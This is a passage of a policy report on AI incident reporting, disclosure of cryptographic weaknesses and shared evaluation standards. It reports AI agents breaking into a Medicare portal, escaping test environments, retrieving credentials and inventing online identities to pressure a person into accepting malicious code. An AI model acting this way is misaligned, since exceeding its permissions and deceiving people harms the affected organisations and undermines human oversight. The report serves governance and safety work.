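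No general UK law requires a developer to tell the government that its model has broken into someone's computers. An organisation that suffers a personal data breach must usually tell the data regulator within 72 hours. Operators of essential services must similarly report serious disruption, and the planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cut their deadline to 24 hours. These duties fall mainly on the victim, who can report an attack only after learning of it. In her September House of Commons letter, Onwurah also asked Narayan what reporting requirements covered incidents such as the Hugging Face attack and whether he thought them adequate.

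The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, and its main law on reporting cyber incidents is aimed at operators of critical infrastructure. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's definition of an incident is narrow, because most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk. A New York law with a 72-hour reporting limit takes effect in January 2027.

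An agent that quietly copies files from a foreign government during an internal test could therefore fall outside all of these duties. Australia had no suitable law either. OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament in October that they could choose whether to notify, and that they would welcome a legal requirement, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

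### The breach in Australia

OpenAI had given an experimental model the ordinary task of researching government spending per person on skin medicines in parts of Victoria. The model ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it gained non-public access to a Medicare statistics portal, ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government agency Services Australia runs the portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records.

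The dates below are in Australian time. Most come from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament and that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) collects the dates on which OpenAI told the other agencies.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
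| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, and notifies Victoria's health department |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and informs the national cyber agency |
| 18 September | OpenAI notifies the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales |
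| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, tells the public, and OpenAI notifies the national health statistics institute |

The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice it and another 29 to tell anyone. Albanese announced it 14 days after OpenAI's email.

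A duty to report within 24 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward by about four weeks, to 13 August. If the government had then acted as quickly as it did, the public would have known by late August. Services Australia could have repaired the flaw sooner, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, would have known about the breach when he met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September. Marles said Altman did not mention it. There is no public evidence that anyone else used the flaw during those four weeks, so the delay may have done little practical harm this time.

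The duty would not have helped during the first 54 days. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack led it to review billions of earlier runs. A deadline that starts at discovery can give a company a reason not to look for incidents, so it needs to come with a duty to keep records and monitor agents while they work.

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, but four weeks of checking did not settle the facts. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In its public account 18 days later, it said the model had retrieved credentials. A brief notice in August, marked as provisional, would probably have been at least as accurate and much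 more useful. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

The Australian side was slow too. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, and a minister said it attracted hoaxes. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September. A duty to report within 24 hours does little good unless someone monitors the address that receives the notice.

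Whether the incident was a "hack" is disputed. The Record, a cyber security news site, found that the portal's own code sent visitors' queries through guest access, so the agent may partly have used the site as it was designed to be used. Bot Mutiny points out that this analysis came before OpenAI's fuller account and does not address the commands or the credentials. A reporting duty that applied only to proven hacking would have given OpenAI a reason to delay its report while lawyers argued over whether the incident qualified.

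In November Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. They include requiring companies to report AI incidents within a fixed time, and those that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. The government hasn't yet set the deadline. Other duties it is considering include managing serious risks and allowing independent assessments, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

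### Testing bodies need to report too

The July 2026 accident happened at AISI, a government laboratory whose job is to prevent such accidents. The agents began taking unauthorised actions on 25 July, and AISI discovered this on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a real person to accept malicious code for a public software project, but the person refused.

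AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing its incident report. It also contacted other affected parties and planned an outside review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In the report, AISI openly acknowledged its own mistakes, including that it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. In September AISI (2026) published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Developers and other testers can use such findings to check their own systems, which is much of the reason for reporting an incident that caused no known harm.

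AISI handled this better than OpenAI handled the Australian breach, but it acted voluntarily and chose what to publish. Any British reporting scheme should cover AISI and send AISI's reports to another body.

### Who should hear about weak encryption

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because the mathematics itself is at fault, and not one company's software, the main remedy is to replace the affected methods. Newer "post-quantum" standards from the US standards institute, NIST, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but they plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years early.

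They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, issued a public warning on 2 December. It said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted material to read later, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. The head of Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company, confirmed that his firm had been briefed. It is not publicly clear which allied governments had been briefed.

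The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) notes that the companies' joint statement suggests they are continuing. They cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and who also argued for careful disclosure. Her case against a pause is convincing, since two rival companies had each found weaknesses within months. It also supports telling allies early, because an ally that does not know about the weaknesses will keep sending secrets that an enemy can store.

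The best order for sharing the finding depends on who can check it, act on it and keep it quiet. The developer's own government and a few independent cryptographers should hear first, because a false alarm could push banks and armies into a rushed change. The other four Five Eyes governments should hear within days. They hold American secrets as well as their own, so the US has a direct interest in protecting their systems.

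NATO members and other close allies with strong cryptographic agencies, such as France, Germany and Japan, should be told next. The companies that run browsers, cloud services and payment networks need to know at about the same time, because they will do much of the work. All other governments should receive practical advice no later than the public does, but the method should be held back until the most important systems have changed.

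Even practical advice can reveal where a weakness lies. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, records that Google and Mozilla announced a move away from P-256, a widely used encryption method, on 3 December. An attacker could reasonably start looking for a flaw there. Allies that hear of the problem only on the day the advice is published therefore have no head start on repairs.

Intelligence agencies also have a conflict of interest. The NSA and GCHQ, the British agency that includes the NCSC, both break codes as well as protect them, so either might gain from keeping a weakness secret. GCHQ has published its process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, and its default is to disclose. The Five Eyes could adopt a similar rule for AI discoveries, under which a decision to withhold one from an ally would lapse after 30 days unless ministers renewed it. Britain could also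 ask developers to tell the NCSC and the US government at the same time, although an American company would be unlikely to do so against its government's wishes.

### A workable reporting scheme

The two cases suggest a scheme with five steps:

1. **Trigger.** A developer or testing body must report if its AI system enters someone else's computers without permission, evades its operator's controls, or causes or nearly causes serious harm. Internal tests count, and nobody has to prove a crime.
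2. **First notice.** Within 24 hours of having good reason to suspect an incident, the organisation tells the affected party and a national contact point with staff on duty day and night. The notice can be incomplete, and the sender may correct it without penalty.
3. **Confidential analysis.** The organisation preserves its records and shows them to a small government team, which looks for the cause and for other victims. In Britain the team could come from the NCSC and AISI, with the NCSC in charge when AISI is the one reporting.
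4. **Warning to affected states.** Once the team identifies a foreign victim or a flaw that other countries share, it contacts its counterparts within a day. Five Eyes channels can carry the sensitive details, and other countries get a version that protects the source.
5. **Public account.** Within 90 days the developer or the government publishes what happened, leaving out only details that would help an attacker or damage an investigation.

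The contact point is essential, but the deadlines are open to debate. The scheme could begin as a clause in the UK's voluntary agreements with developers, and other countries could join by naming their own contact points. Making the scheme compulsory in the UK would require legislation.

### Leaks, secrets and too many reports

Anthropic's separate research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards, is a recent test of whether findings shared in confidence stay confidential. Anthropic shared the findings privately with several cryptographers in November. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) reports that by 26 November Nature was speculating about a devastating breakthrough. Three days later someone who had been briefed posted the title of a paper in scrambled form, and others had unscrambled it by the next morning. Anthropic published that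 evening, and independent experts found no practical danger to the standards in use.

The secret leaked within weeks, mostly causing public alarm. A leak about a flaw that attackers could use immediately would be far worse. The scheme should therefore keep the first group it warns small and prepare a public statement in case the warning leaks.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection. Services Australia needed to know which page the agent had used, what it had taken and how to close the gap. None of that would have revealed how OpenAI trains its models. The confidential analysis may require more information, but the government team can read sensitive records without publishing them or passing them to other countries.

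Under-reporting is a bigger problem, because a developer can hide what only it has seen. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* reports that OpenAI initially chose not to disclose some earlier incidents. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that OpenAI added a fire history service in New South Wales to its list of Australian agencies after its first apology. Australia's plan to treat developers that report incidents promptly more leniently should help if the penalty for concealment is much heavier. Outside detection also helps. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, linked OpenAI to groups of agents that had probed the Australian health institute's website in May and June, and OpenAI said that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing.

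A low threshold could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Project Glasswing alone found more than 10,000 serious software flaws within weeks. If each one counted as an incident, officials would soon neglect the contact point, as happened with the inbox in Canberra. Flaws that a model finds with permission should go straight to the software's maintainers. Minor incidents could go into a monthly summary, leaving the 24-hour notice for unauthorised access, evasion of controls and serious harm. A government can raise the threshold later if it receives too many reports, but it cannot easily tell how many incidents go unreported because the threshold is too high.

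## Common tests and technical standards

When AISI warns another government that a new model can take over a small company network, officials there need to know how AISI tested the model before they can decide what to do. Common methods let countries use each other's results without repeating the tests, and developers can later be required to use some of those methods. Governments have made more progress on developing common methods than on requiring developers to use them.

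### From a measurement to a rule

Most people who work on frontier AI safety agree that it needs standards, but *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that they often don't make clear what they mean by the word. It helps to distinguish five terms. A measurement is a number, such as the share of hacking tasks that a model completes. An evaluation also includes the choices about how to measure, such as which tasks to set and whether to switch the safeguards off. A technical standard fixes those choices in writing, and a regulation requires someone to follow the standard or to reach a certain result. Under mutual recognition, two countries accept each other's tests or certificates instead of repeating them.

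Suppose AISI finds that a model completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks. AISI publishes its method, and Canadian testers repeat the evaluation and get a similar result. A standards body turns the method into a technical standard. Parliament then requires developers to run the evaluation before selling a model in Britain, Canada does the same, and the two countries agree to accept each other's results.

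Most test methods are never written into law. A flawed method does more damage the closer it gets to that stage, because AISI can fix a badly worded task in an afternoon, but amending a law takes months.

### Why two testers can get different scores

In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, verified the score. But that run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and in the standard setup Astra scored 70.3 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent in the standard setup, according to the blogger thezvi. Comparing Astra's 100 with Fable's 79 would therefore give the wrong impression of which model did better on the standard test.

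Both of Astra's scores are useful. The adapted setup gives a better idea of what the model can do when someone builds suitable software around it, as a determined criminal would. The standard setup is better for comparing models under the same conditions. A government that receives a score without a description of the setup can't tell which of these purposes it suits.

Chance also affects scores. If a model's true pass rate is *p* and testers give it *n* tasks, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 50 tasks and a pass rate near 50 per cent, the margin is about 14 percentage points either way. The margin for the difference between two such scores is larger by a factor of √2, so two institutes' scores for the same model could differ by almost 20 points through chance alone.

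| Tasks | Margin on one score | Margin on the gap between two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | ±20 points |
| 156 | ±8 points | ±11 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±7 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±4 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks, which is easy with quiz questions but very difficult with simulated attacks that run for hours.

These figures assume that each institute draws its own tasks from a large pool of similar ones. If both use the same 50 tasks, their scores differ only because the model's performance varies from run to run, which is a good argument for a shared set. But a flaw in the shared set misleads every institute, and if the answers leak into training data, every institute's scores rise.

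### The Network

The Network is the main forum for agreeing on methods. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched it at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* records that Germany and Italy had signed the Network's founding statement and were potential members, but Kenya took the last place. The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

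Members met in San Diego in December 2025, and the group took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) quoted a draft document that presented the change as a "re-focus". The next day, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* confirmed the new name and announced that the UK would become Network Coordinator.

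The new name describes the group's work quite well, since none of its joint tests had been meant to decide whether a particular model was safe. As coordinator, Britain can usefully shape the agenda and lead the drafting, but it has no publicly known power to make a member adopt a method or release a result.

### What the joint tests found

The members have published three joint tests, each mainly an experiment on testing itself.

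| Published | Models | Tasks | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading, and knowledge in 14 languages | Small differences in setup can move a score by several points |
| June 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Requests for harmful help in ten languages | Testing safeguards across languages needs native speakers |
| July 2025 | Four models, unnamed in the report | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, plus hacking | Agents are harder to test, and automated graders often misjudge them |

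In the 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama model on the same school mathematics problems. Llama scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in the UK's and 96.4 in the US's. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the model's final answer and in how much they let the model write. After these were corrected, Singapore's result rose to 96.2 per cent. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* treats this as a lesson about method. It is a reassuring one, because sharing their work let the institutes find the fault within weeks.

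The scores differed more on the reading test, where the US scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. Nobody had made a mistake, but the institutes had measured slightly different things. The US institute had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions. The British and American margins of error were under half a point, so thousands more questions would not have closed the gap.

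Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second test, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). That test used ordinary conversations, whereas the third gave the models tools and let them act as agents.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third test in detail. Singapore led the part on fraud and data leaks, in which two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. To pass, an agent had to refuse a criminal request, ignore a malicious instruction hidden in a file or website, or handle an innocent but risky task safely. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data moved.

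A large closed model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46 per cent. A smaller open-weight model averaged 23 per cent. In the earlier conversation test, pass rates in some categories reached about 99 per cent. The two tests used different models and tasks, so the real drop may be smaller than these figures suggest, but it is consistent with the concern that a model may help carry out a crime even if it refuses to explain how.

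An agent could fail a test by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing a harmless request or using its tools incorrectly. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks failed in execution. A country that bought the smaller model might therefore be getting an incompetent assistant as much as an unsafe one. Seah and colleagues recommend separate pass rates for each kind of scenario, which would help buyers distinguish incompetence from unsafe behaviour.

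The larger model's 24-point gap between its best and worst languages is too big to be chance alone. But different people marked each language, and the translations varied in quality, so the gap may not be due only to differences in the model's safety.

The graders were a bigger problem. Two other AI models marked the agents' work, and then humans did. One AI grader disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The AI graders were usually too lenient, and in one case they judged a request to move money out of stolen accounts to be harmless. Disagreement tended to be highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so if a British institute relied on automated grading, its results would be least reliable in the languages its staff were least able to check. The Network's members supplied native speakers, who worked on about 1,200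 translated tasks. Few institutes could have done that alone, and it is probably the best example so far of what membership provides.

Britain led the hacking tests. AISI, Australia and the EU's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, ran two open-weight models on two public task sets, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and Intercode (79 generally easier ones). The choice of task set affected the success rate more than anything else the testers varied. Rewording the agent's instructions made no significant difference. On Intercode, each model solved about half of the tasks on some attempts but not others, so a single attempt is weak evidence of a model's ability. Five attempts per task removed most of the avoidable uncertainty, and ten attempts removed little more.

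The two models also gained almost nothing from using more than a million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). But AISI has since found that larger token budgets raise success rates on hacking tasks. If the Network had set a million tokens as its standard limit in 2025, its members would now be underestimating what newer models can do.

Seah and colleagues do not list the United States among the participants, although the hacking tests used a version of Cybench that CAISI had written. The United States has not left the Network, and NIST announced the points agreed in San Diego in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, published on a US government website.

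### What members agreed in San Diego

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement:

1. Decide what an evaluation is for before running it.
2. Report methods openly enough for others to repeat the work.
3. Match the setup to the aim, whether that is the model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
4. Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
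5. Describe each evaluation separately.
6. Make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
7. Give margins of error and make the test resemble real use.
8. Consider different languages and cultures.

Most scientists would find these points obvious, but the pilot had shown that even well-funded government laboratories could get the third wrong. It also helps to have the EU and the US agree on all the points in the same document.

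Members did not settle whether every evaluation should start from a theory of how the model could cause harm, what to test first when money is limited, or how much to publish when the details could help criminals. They also disagreed about how flexible a common report template should be, and did not know how best to test a whole AI system, including its tools and safeguards, rather than the model alone.

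The report template matters most for sharing results between governments. A very flexible template would let each institute leave out the settings that explain its score, but a rigid one might not suit tests as different as a chemistry quiz and a three-day cyber-attack. A short list of compulsory facts followed by free text would probably avoid both problems.

### What the Seoul document added

In July 2026 members of the Network (NAAIMES) met in Seoul and completed their first detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance turns several of the San Diego principles into instructions for independent testers.

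The members say that, for results to be comparable, every model's answers should always be marked in the same way. Prompts and settings should also be the same when the aim is to compare models under identical conditions, but may differ when the aim is to find out the best each model can do. Under this rule, the British and American reading scores from 2024 could both be valid, provided that each team stated its aim.

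The guidance also covers what it calls capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model performs as well as the evaluation requires. Testers risk tuning their prompts to the same questions they will report, which would inflate the score. They should therefore divide the tasks into three separate groups: perhaps two to five tasks for early experiments, about 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final run, which testers should not look at until then.

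This is sound practice, but it is hard to follow with small tests. A set of 50 tasks would leave only 10 to 15 for the final score, with a margin of error of 25 to 31 percentage points. The members describe the percentages as a rule of thumb. Institutes that want to follow the advice will need much larger sets of tasks, and building those together would be a good use of the Network.

Testers should keep complete logs and record the exact model version, the company hosting it, the settings, and whether its safeguards were on. A hosting company may serve a degraded copy of a model, so two testers can get different results from models with the same name. Testers should also compare automated grading with human judgement on a sample. They should look for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online, and for signs that the model has detected the test, though it may do so without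 mentioning it.

The guidance's main weakness is that it does not cover attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a novice, tests of how a model tends to behave, or the interpretation of results. It also refers readers elsewhere for the problems of testing agents. These subjects include most of AISI's concerns about frontier models. For now, the guidance will be more useful to a company that checks chatbots for a bank than to a government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. The members plan to work on agents next.

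UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises some members' own answers to the open questions. Canada's institute favours publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous test questions and ways around safeguards. France's institute advises testers to ask which decision a result could change, and to begin with a light test that shows whether a longer one is worthwhile. Singapore's institute addresses testing whole systems. The Network has not adopted these views as common rules.

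### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

The Network's guidance is not binding. It could gain force if a formal standards body adopted it, a buyer required it, access to models depended on following it, or a law mandated it.

The main international standards body for AI is SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC. It had published 33 standards by November 2024, according to ANSI's *US Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate shows that a company has suitable procedures, but not that its newest model is safe. Work on frontier models is more recent. In June 2026 an American standards committee, INCITS, invited companies, officials and academics to help write a framework for managing the risks of these models (ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*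 (2026)).

An international standard typically takes around three years to write, and AISI's hardest hacking test did not stay useful that long. Standards bodies would therefore do better to specify how testers run and report an evaluation than to specify the tasks or the pass mark. Institutes could then replace the tasks as models improve.

Buyers can move faster. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers on some contracts to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate for basic computer security. It could likewise require AI suppliers to provide test results in the form the Network recommends. This would need no new law and would give British assurance firms work. The requirement would not affect models not sold to the government, and a small buyer might find that a large developer declined to bid.

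Access to frontier models could become another source of pressure on Britain to follow common standards. At the G7 summit in June 2026, AI executives proposed a forum in which democracies would develop such standards. Chris Lehane of OpenAI hoped they would help ensure "continued access to the frontier models", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted the US to lead the standards body, and Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* argued that governments should take up the idea and give it legal force. If the US ever made following a standard a condition of access, Britain would be under stronger pressure to comply than any voluntary text creates. Britain would therefore benefit from helping to write the standard before that happens.

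### The EU AI Act and British firms

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act applies to companies that sell AI systems or models in the EU, wherever they are based, and in some cases to companies outside the EU whose systems produce results that people use there.

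The Act leaves much of the detail to the voluntary code of practice. A developer that signs and follows the code has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, while others must persuade the Commission by other means. NAAIMES notes that the code requires evaluations to be valid in themselves, to carry over to real conditions and to be reproducible. These closely resemble what the Network's members agreed in San Diego. The EU's AI Office helped to develop the Network's methods, so AISI may have some indirect influence on how the EU judges tests, though the UK has no vote on the Act or the code.

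The EU AI Act's effect on British companies depends on what they sell and where. A firm in Leeds that builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model and sells it in Dublin must meet the Act's rules for recruitment tools, while OpenAI is responsible for the underlying model. If the firm retrained the model very heavily, it could take on some of a developer's duties. If it sells only in Britain and nobody in the EU uses the results, the Act does not apply.

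The Commission gained powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported. For the leading developers, the percentage sets the maximum fine, because it exceeds €15 million for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

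According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's research exemption covers those tests, so the Commission cannot act on them. If the Commission proceeds and wins, developers may have to contain their internal tests more carefully, which would make people in Britain safer even though Britain had no part in the case. If it loses, EU law will have much the same gap as British law.

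### Could Britain accept EU or American checks?

Countries already accept each other's approvals for other products. Under a 1958 UN agreement, dozens of countries do so for car parts such as brakes and lights. Recognition can also go one way. Britain accepts the EU's CE mark on toys and machinery, although the EU does not accept the British equivalent.

Mutual recognition would cover less for frontier AI than the term suggests. Britain does not require developers to pass any test before selling a frontier model, so it has no test to waive. In the EU, developers evaluate their own models and report to the AI Office, which can then investigate but does not certify the models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement and does not license them. Britain would therefore be accepting evidence about a model, and would still have to decide how to act on it.

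AISI could save a lot of work by accepting evidence from its partners. If CAISI had run a routine set of chemistry questions and supplied complete logs, AISI could rerun a tenth of the questions as a check and spend the time saved on new work. Developers would also receive fewer duplicate requests for information. In September, when AISI could not test Mythos 5.1, a detailed CAISI report would have given it useful evidence about the model.

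If Britain relied entirely on others' tests, it would lose a second chance to find faults. Suppose two institutes each have a 70 per cent chance of spotting a particular weakness. If they work independently, there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one will find it. In practice a second test would add less, because institutes that use the same methods tend to miss the same things. Common protocols therefore make a second opinion less independent, even though they make results easier to compare.

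Britain would also lose some control over timing and what counts as an acceptable risk. An American result might arrive only after the US government had decided what to share, and the EU's reports are confidential. AISI's testers would get less practice, and developers would have less reason to deal with AISI directly. These losses would be hard to reverse if the US or the EU later weakened its checks.

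Britain should accept other institutes' results on routine, automated tests, checking the logs and occasionally repeating the tests, but keep running its own tests of hacking, biological risks and safeguards. It could also ask developers to send AISI the safety reports they already prepare for the EU, which would take them little extra work.

Mutual recognition could help British assurance firms more than it helps AISI. EU law lets foreign testing bodies certify some high-risk systems only if their country has an agreement with the EU. The renewed partnership with Canada aims for standards that would "enable recognition" of good security practice, but a British firm would gain far more from access to the EU market.

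### AISI's proposed standards

AISI's proposed standards are due before the G20 leaders meet in Miami later in December, as EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reported. AISI does not appear to have published them by 5 December, so it is not yet clear whether it will propose methods for testing models, duties for developers or both.

Testing methods would be easier to agree on. In September all the G20 countries endorsed the American-drafted Carolina Principles, which favour rules for particular sectors and discourage new AI regulators, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. A common way to run and report tests needs no new regulator, and it might appeal in China too. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026)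 call for coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". They assessed 24 countries and found most weaker in technical evaluation than in setting up institutions.

The joint tests suggest what a useful first standard would contain. Anyone reporting a result would state:

- the exact version of the model, who hosted it, and whether its safeguards were on
- whether the setup was common to all models or adapted to this one
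- the number of tasks and attempts, the limit on time or tokens, and the margin of error
- who or what marked the answers, and how often human markers disagreed
- what the tester has withheld, and why

This would fit on one page and would have exposed every major discrepancy in the 2024 pilot. AISI could have three institutes test the same model separately, fill in the page and publish how far apart their scores were before it asks 20 governments to adopt it.

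## Sharing research, computing power and economic gains

Taking part in a common test costs money and staff time, so a government with no frontier developers of its own may ask what it gets in return. Greater safety is a weak incentive, because a country can benefit from others' work without contributing. But members of an agreement can reserve other benefits for themselves, such as research grants, time on a supercomputer or help with setting up a testing team.

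In the earlier example of 20 countries, a members-only benefit worth more than £2 million to each country would outweigh what it gains by staying out. Providing that benefit to all 20 might cost a little over £40 million, while full cooperation would make them £3 billion better off in total.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relies partly on shared benefits to encourage countries to join. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the treaty entitles them to share in civilian nuclear technology. Nearly every state has joined, although most also had security reasons to do so. The benefits did not stop North Korea from announcing its withdrawal in 2003.

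A single grant gives a country a reason to join a partnership but not to stay in it. Computing time provided every year gives it a reason to stay, because it would lose that time by leaving. The supplier can also put pressure on the country by threatening to withdraw the computing time, so it matters what the country would keep if each benefit ended.

| Benefit | What the partner gets | What remains if cooperation ends |
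|---|---|---|
| Joint research | Findings, and experience for its scientists | Most of both |
| Shared compute | Time on someone else's machines | The results of finished work |
| Investment | Data centres, offices and jobs | Buildings and power lines, and perhaps the chips |
| Help with testing | Training, software and advice | A team that can test models itself |

### AISI's Alignment Project

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. AISI announced the Alignment Project, a fund for this research, in summer 2025. By February 2026 the fund had over £27 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI awarded the first grants that month, to 60 projects in eight countries, and planned to open a second round that summer.

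The average grant would have been about £450,000 if the first round had used the whole fund. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Researchers can also get computing time, and AISI's scientists mentor them.

The public funders include Australia's AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and two British research agencies, UKRI and ARIA. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic and investment funds also contribute. Google was not on the February list, though a Google DeepMind scientist sits on the advisory board.

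OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and said its money would not influence which projects AISI chose. A funder that relies on developers' money could still become reluctant to support work that embarrasses them. Contributions from several companies and governments make that less likely, because no single withdrawal would close the fund.

AISI's annual budget is two and a half times the project's funding. The first grants were made less than ten months ago, so the numbers of projects and countries involved are little evidence of whether the research will make AI safer. Other governments have less reason to join because academics usually publish their findings, which non-members can read for free. Beyond access to the findings, funders mostly gain contact with AISI and some influence over the questions researchers ask.

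### Which research rivals can share

In May 2026 more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the Chinese companies Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, and AISI contributed to the resulting document in a personal capacity. The document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), argues that rivals can cooperate in "areas of mutual interest", where sharing carries little risk for them. It compares this to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus share safety information while competing for sales.

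Their examples include methods for evaluating risks, standards for managing them, and risk thresholds, which are the levels of danger at which a developer must act. They also consider the misuse of open-weight models a shared problem.

Bengio and colleagues make an exception for sensitive intellectual property. This protects commercial secrets but does not always cover dangerous information. A set of difficult hacking tasks, for example, could help a criminal even if it contains no trade secrets.

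Safety research can also make AI more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them working on safety, published a way to train AI systems using human judgements of their behaviour. The technique later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT, which intensified the race to build stronger models.

Three questions can help officials decide what to share:

1. Would a developer with no interest in safety want this result?
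2. Would an attacker want it?
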